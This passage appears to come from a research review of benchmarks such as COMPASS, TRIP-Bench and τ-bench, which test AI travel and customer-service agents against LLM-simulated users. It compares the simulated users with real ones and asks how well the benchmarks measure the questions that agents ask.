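Both models did best when the budget came last. When it came first, they often went over it while changing a hotel or restaurant to satisfy the next constraint. An agent that asks about the budget early therefore has to check its plan against the budget again after every later answer.

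In another 134 cases, the second turn added a wish that the budget could not cover, such as eating at a certain type of restaurant several times "if possible". The right response was to keep to the budget, but two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama, exceeded it in 59% and 62% of cases. A human travel agent would probably have pointed out the conflict and asked the traveller what to do. The models had no one to ask, so the test measures whether they can adapt a plan, not whether they can find out what a traveller wants.

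COMPASS covers trips to 20 US national parks, with GPT-5 playing the traveller. In one task, a solo hiker wants the cheapest six-night stay near Death Valley, for at most $1,400. The hiker mentions only later that the hotel must have air conditioning and be within 40 km of the park. A program rewrites the traveller's instructions at every turn, including which requirement to reveal next. Some travellers check suggestions carefully, some miss mistakes, and some demand reasons.

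The main finding is that agents often choose an acceptable trip when a better one exists. GPT-5 met all the requirements on 86.9% of tasks, but its choice was among the best tenth of acceptable trips on only 58.0% of tasks. Qwen3-32B met all the requirements on 78.0% of the hotel-only tasks, but on only 2.9% of those that also needed flights and a permit.

The agent's questions matter little here, because the traveller states the goal openly and the script brings out the other requirements. Qin and colleagues measure efficiency by counting only the turns after the traveller has disclosed everything. They also report that full disclosure came at the same point in the conversation whichever model was the agent, and treat this as evidence that the simulated traveller is consistent. In a test of elicitation, the same result would be a bad sign, because an agent that asks good questions should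 get the full list of requirements sooner.

TRIP-Bench (ICML 2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to play the traveller in conversations of up to 15 user turns. GPT-5.2 was the best-performing agent, but its plans passed every check on only 49% of the easy tasks and 18.5% of all tasks. Under a looser standard that allows two planning faults and one missed requirement, the overall figure rises to 45%.

One group of tasks comes close to testing hidden preferences. The traveller speaks ambiguously until the agent asks for clarification or makes a mistake. However, the traveller gives the same correction after a wrong guess as after a good question. No model passed every check on any of these tasks, and the best loose score was 26%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 26% on them in conversation and 32% when it received each task in a single message. If that message stated the requirements plainly, most of the failures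 had little to do with finding out what the traveller meant.

Shen and colleagues also tested what happens when the traveller stops pointing out the agent's mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.2's strict pass rate on easy tasks fell from 31% to 12%. A benchmark whose traveller notices every error may therefore make an agent look much more reliable than it would be with a distracted customer.

### Real customers and simulated ones

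The two best direct comparisons of simulated and real users come from customer service. Both use τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent handles airline or shop requests from a simulated customer. As in the travel benchmarks, the customer gets written instructions that the agent cannot see.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o, as the agent, succeeded on 67.0% of 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A reader could easily mistake such a nine-point gain for an improvement in the agent.

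They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, and gave each person four of 18 tasks. GPT-4o had attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and the set included three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Its average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With US participants it was 45.2%.

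That difference is small, but the errors within the groups were larger and partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times out of five. Part of the first gap would appear even if the tasks were repeated with simulated customers. If the agent solves a task one time in five on average, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the hardest group probably includes tasks that are difficult but possible. This doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although that group has only three tasks, so one unusual task can change its average a lot.

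The gap also depended on who the customer was. The last column shows the difference from the simulated success rate, averaged over the six groups of tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
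| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two US dialects remained significant after controlling for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%. Differences between countries were not significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40% and 62%, respectively. People misunderstood things or did only part of what their instructions required. Confirming questions are meant to catch some of these "user errors", so simulated customers who make fewer of them give the agent less reason to ask.

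*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on all 165 airline and shop tasks. GPT-5.2, the agent throughout, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%.

They scored each simulator's similarity to people on several kinds of behaviour. If a behaviour occurs at rate *M* in the simulator and *H* in people, the similarity is

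2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*) × 100.

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity score of 48. Several of the tested models also simulate the traveller in travel benchmarks, or are closely related to models that do.

| Simulated customer | Where it plays the traveller | Style | Information given | Clarification | Gap in success rate |
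|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | UserBench, Collaborative Gym | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 9.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | InfoPO's version of the UserBench trips | 40.6 | 84.7 | 70.2 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5 | COMPASS | 49.7 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 10.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | *ACCORD* | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 17.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | TRIP-Bench uses V3.2 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 11.9 points |
| *Another group of people* | – | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 8.1 points |

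The models differ most from people in style, but that difference may matter least. GPT-4o has the least human style in the table, yet its gap in success rate is close to the gap between two groups of people. A newer model is not necessarily a better stand-in for people, since GPT-5.1 has the largest gap of the five.

How much information the customer volunteers matters more when testing whether agents ask questions. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers who open with a full name, email address, order number and date. A real customer might give only a first name and say they want to return something, which leaves the agent more to ask. Travel benchmarks limit this oversharing by instructing the simulated traveller to hold details back, so the scores in the table, which come from τ-bench's own instructions, may not carry over exactly to those benchmarks.

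Real people can make the task easier. In Collaborative Gym, real users ended up with a plan more often than simulated users, partly because they did some of the work themselves. A lower success rate also doesn't necessarily mean a simulator is more realistic. Success rates with four models trained specifically to imitate people were lower than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the role's instructions.

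τ-bench's automatic check is an uncertain measure of success, because participants often disagreed with it. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Simulated users can also be too easily pleased. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes one that asked for image files and called the result "perfect" although the agent had delivered none. A simulated traveller might similarly approve an itinerary that lacks a hotel.

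*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) distinguishes between simulators that sound like customers and those that make the same decisions as customers. Suppose that of 50 keen and 50 doubtful real travellers, 45 keen ones and 5 doubtful ones book. A simulator in which 25 of each book gets the total right, but it would be useless for learning how to treat a doubtful customer. The paper requires a simulator to match the decisions of buyers and non-buyers separately.

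### How professional travel agents ask

For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. They identified 11 things people do with constraints and preferences while planning, only one of which is asking the traveller to state them.

Travellers often couldn't state their preferences. One said, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask." Another became interested in autumn leaves only after seeing a picture of red maples, then searched for places where the colour would last until the trip. The travel agents sent out intake forms but found that clients disliked them and often left them incomplete, so the agents learned most of what they needed in conversation.

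One travel agent starts by asking new clients about a memorable experience on a past trip, and if a client describes a dinner in Paris, concludes that food matters to them. Another travel agent, when a client mentions hiking, asks whether they mean an easy paved path or a dirt trail through the mountains. Benchmarks reward only some of these habits.

| What the travel agents do | How benchmarks treat it |
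|---|---|
| Ask about a memorable past trip | the UserBench traveller would probably ask for a more specific question |
| Narrow down a broad word such as "hiking" | UserBench and VagueBench reward it if it matches a stored preference |
| Show itineraries from earlier clients | ReSHAPE rewards showing plans, and *ACCORD* rewards describing options |
| Question an impossible request, such as four days in the Maldives | Ask-before-Plan and Trip+ reward it |
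| Leave some choices open until the trip | TravelPlanner and TRIP-Bench require a complete plan |

Simulated travellers differ most clearly from real ones when the agent asks about a past trip. The question mentions no hotel feature or price, but a real client's answer can reveal several preferences at once, including some the client would not have thought to list. Most simulated travellers have no past trips to describe. The TRIP-Bench traveller is not allowed to invent facts, so it would have to say something like "I don't remember." TravelBench's simulated user could answer from its hidden profile if the profile included past trips.

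The checklist of features that an agent may learn from these benchmarks resembles the intake form more than the conversation. But the interviews record what travel agents say they do, and Sun and colleagues recruited travel agents with good online reviews and did not test whether the question about Paris leads to a better trip than ten questions about hotel features. The travellers tried two AI planning tools in summer 2024, so their complaints are weak evidence about current tools.

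### The case for simulation

Researchers have good reasons to use simulated travellers. A training run like UserRL's needs millions of user replies, more than any group of volunteers could supply. Even for testing, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes human role-play as slow, costly and inconsistent from one person to the next. Recorded conversations are cheap to replay, but a recorded "yes" or "that one" makes no sense once the agent asks a different question.

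Simulation also makes results easier to repeat. Across five runs of COMPASS, Claude Sonnet 4 met all the requirements on 66.1% to 68.8% of tasks. Researchers can also change one rule and keep everything else the same, as Shen and colleagues did when they stopped the simulated traveller from reporting mistakes.

The main advantage of simulated travellers is that researchers know their exact preferences, so a benchmark can record when an agent fails to ask about one, even if nobody reading the conversation would notice.

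These advantages depend on the simulated traveller following its rules, and several groups have checked this.

- Independent annotators read 198 replies from COMPASS. The traveller failed to reveal a requirement as instructed in 4.0% of them and invented a requirement or preference in 6.1%. The sample averaged 4.4 replies per conversation, so if the inventions were spread at random, about a quarter of conversations contained one.
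- Shen and colleagues checked 104 turns and found that the traveller's messages reflected its instructions in 98% of them.
- *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) had a model judge audit a simulated user who was supposed to give one detail at a time. Depending on the assistant it was talking to, 20% or 31% of its answers contained two or more hidden details.

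Leaks like those in the last audit can inflate an agent's score for asking. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) links them to a wider pattern in which models playing a role reveal knowledge the character shouldn't have. Regular audits can catch these leaks, but they only test whether simulated travellers follow their rules, so a traveller that perfectly follows an unrealistic rule would pass.

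Checks against people are rarer. ReSHAPE's study of 20 students, for instance, tested how its simulated traveller judges plans, but not how it answers questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same. When they rewrote the instructions for GPT-5-mini as a simulator to match what they had learned about people, some behaviours improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

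Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each used a single agent with its human participants. Raising every agent's score by the same amount would not change the ranking, but a talkative simulator helps agents more if they rarely ask questions. Suppose that, with reticent people, an agent that asks good questions succeeds 70% of the time and one that rarely asks succeeds 40% of the time. With a simulated traveller who volunteers nearly everything, they might score 75% and 72%, and the benchmark would miss most of the difference it was built to measure.
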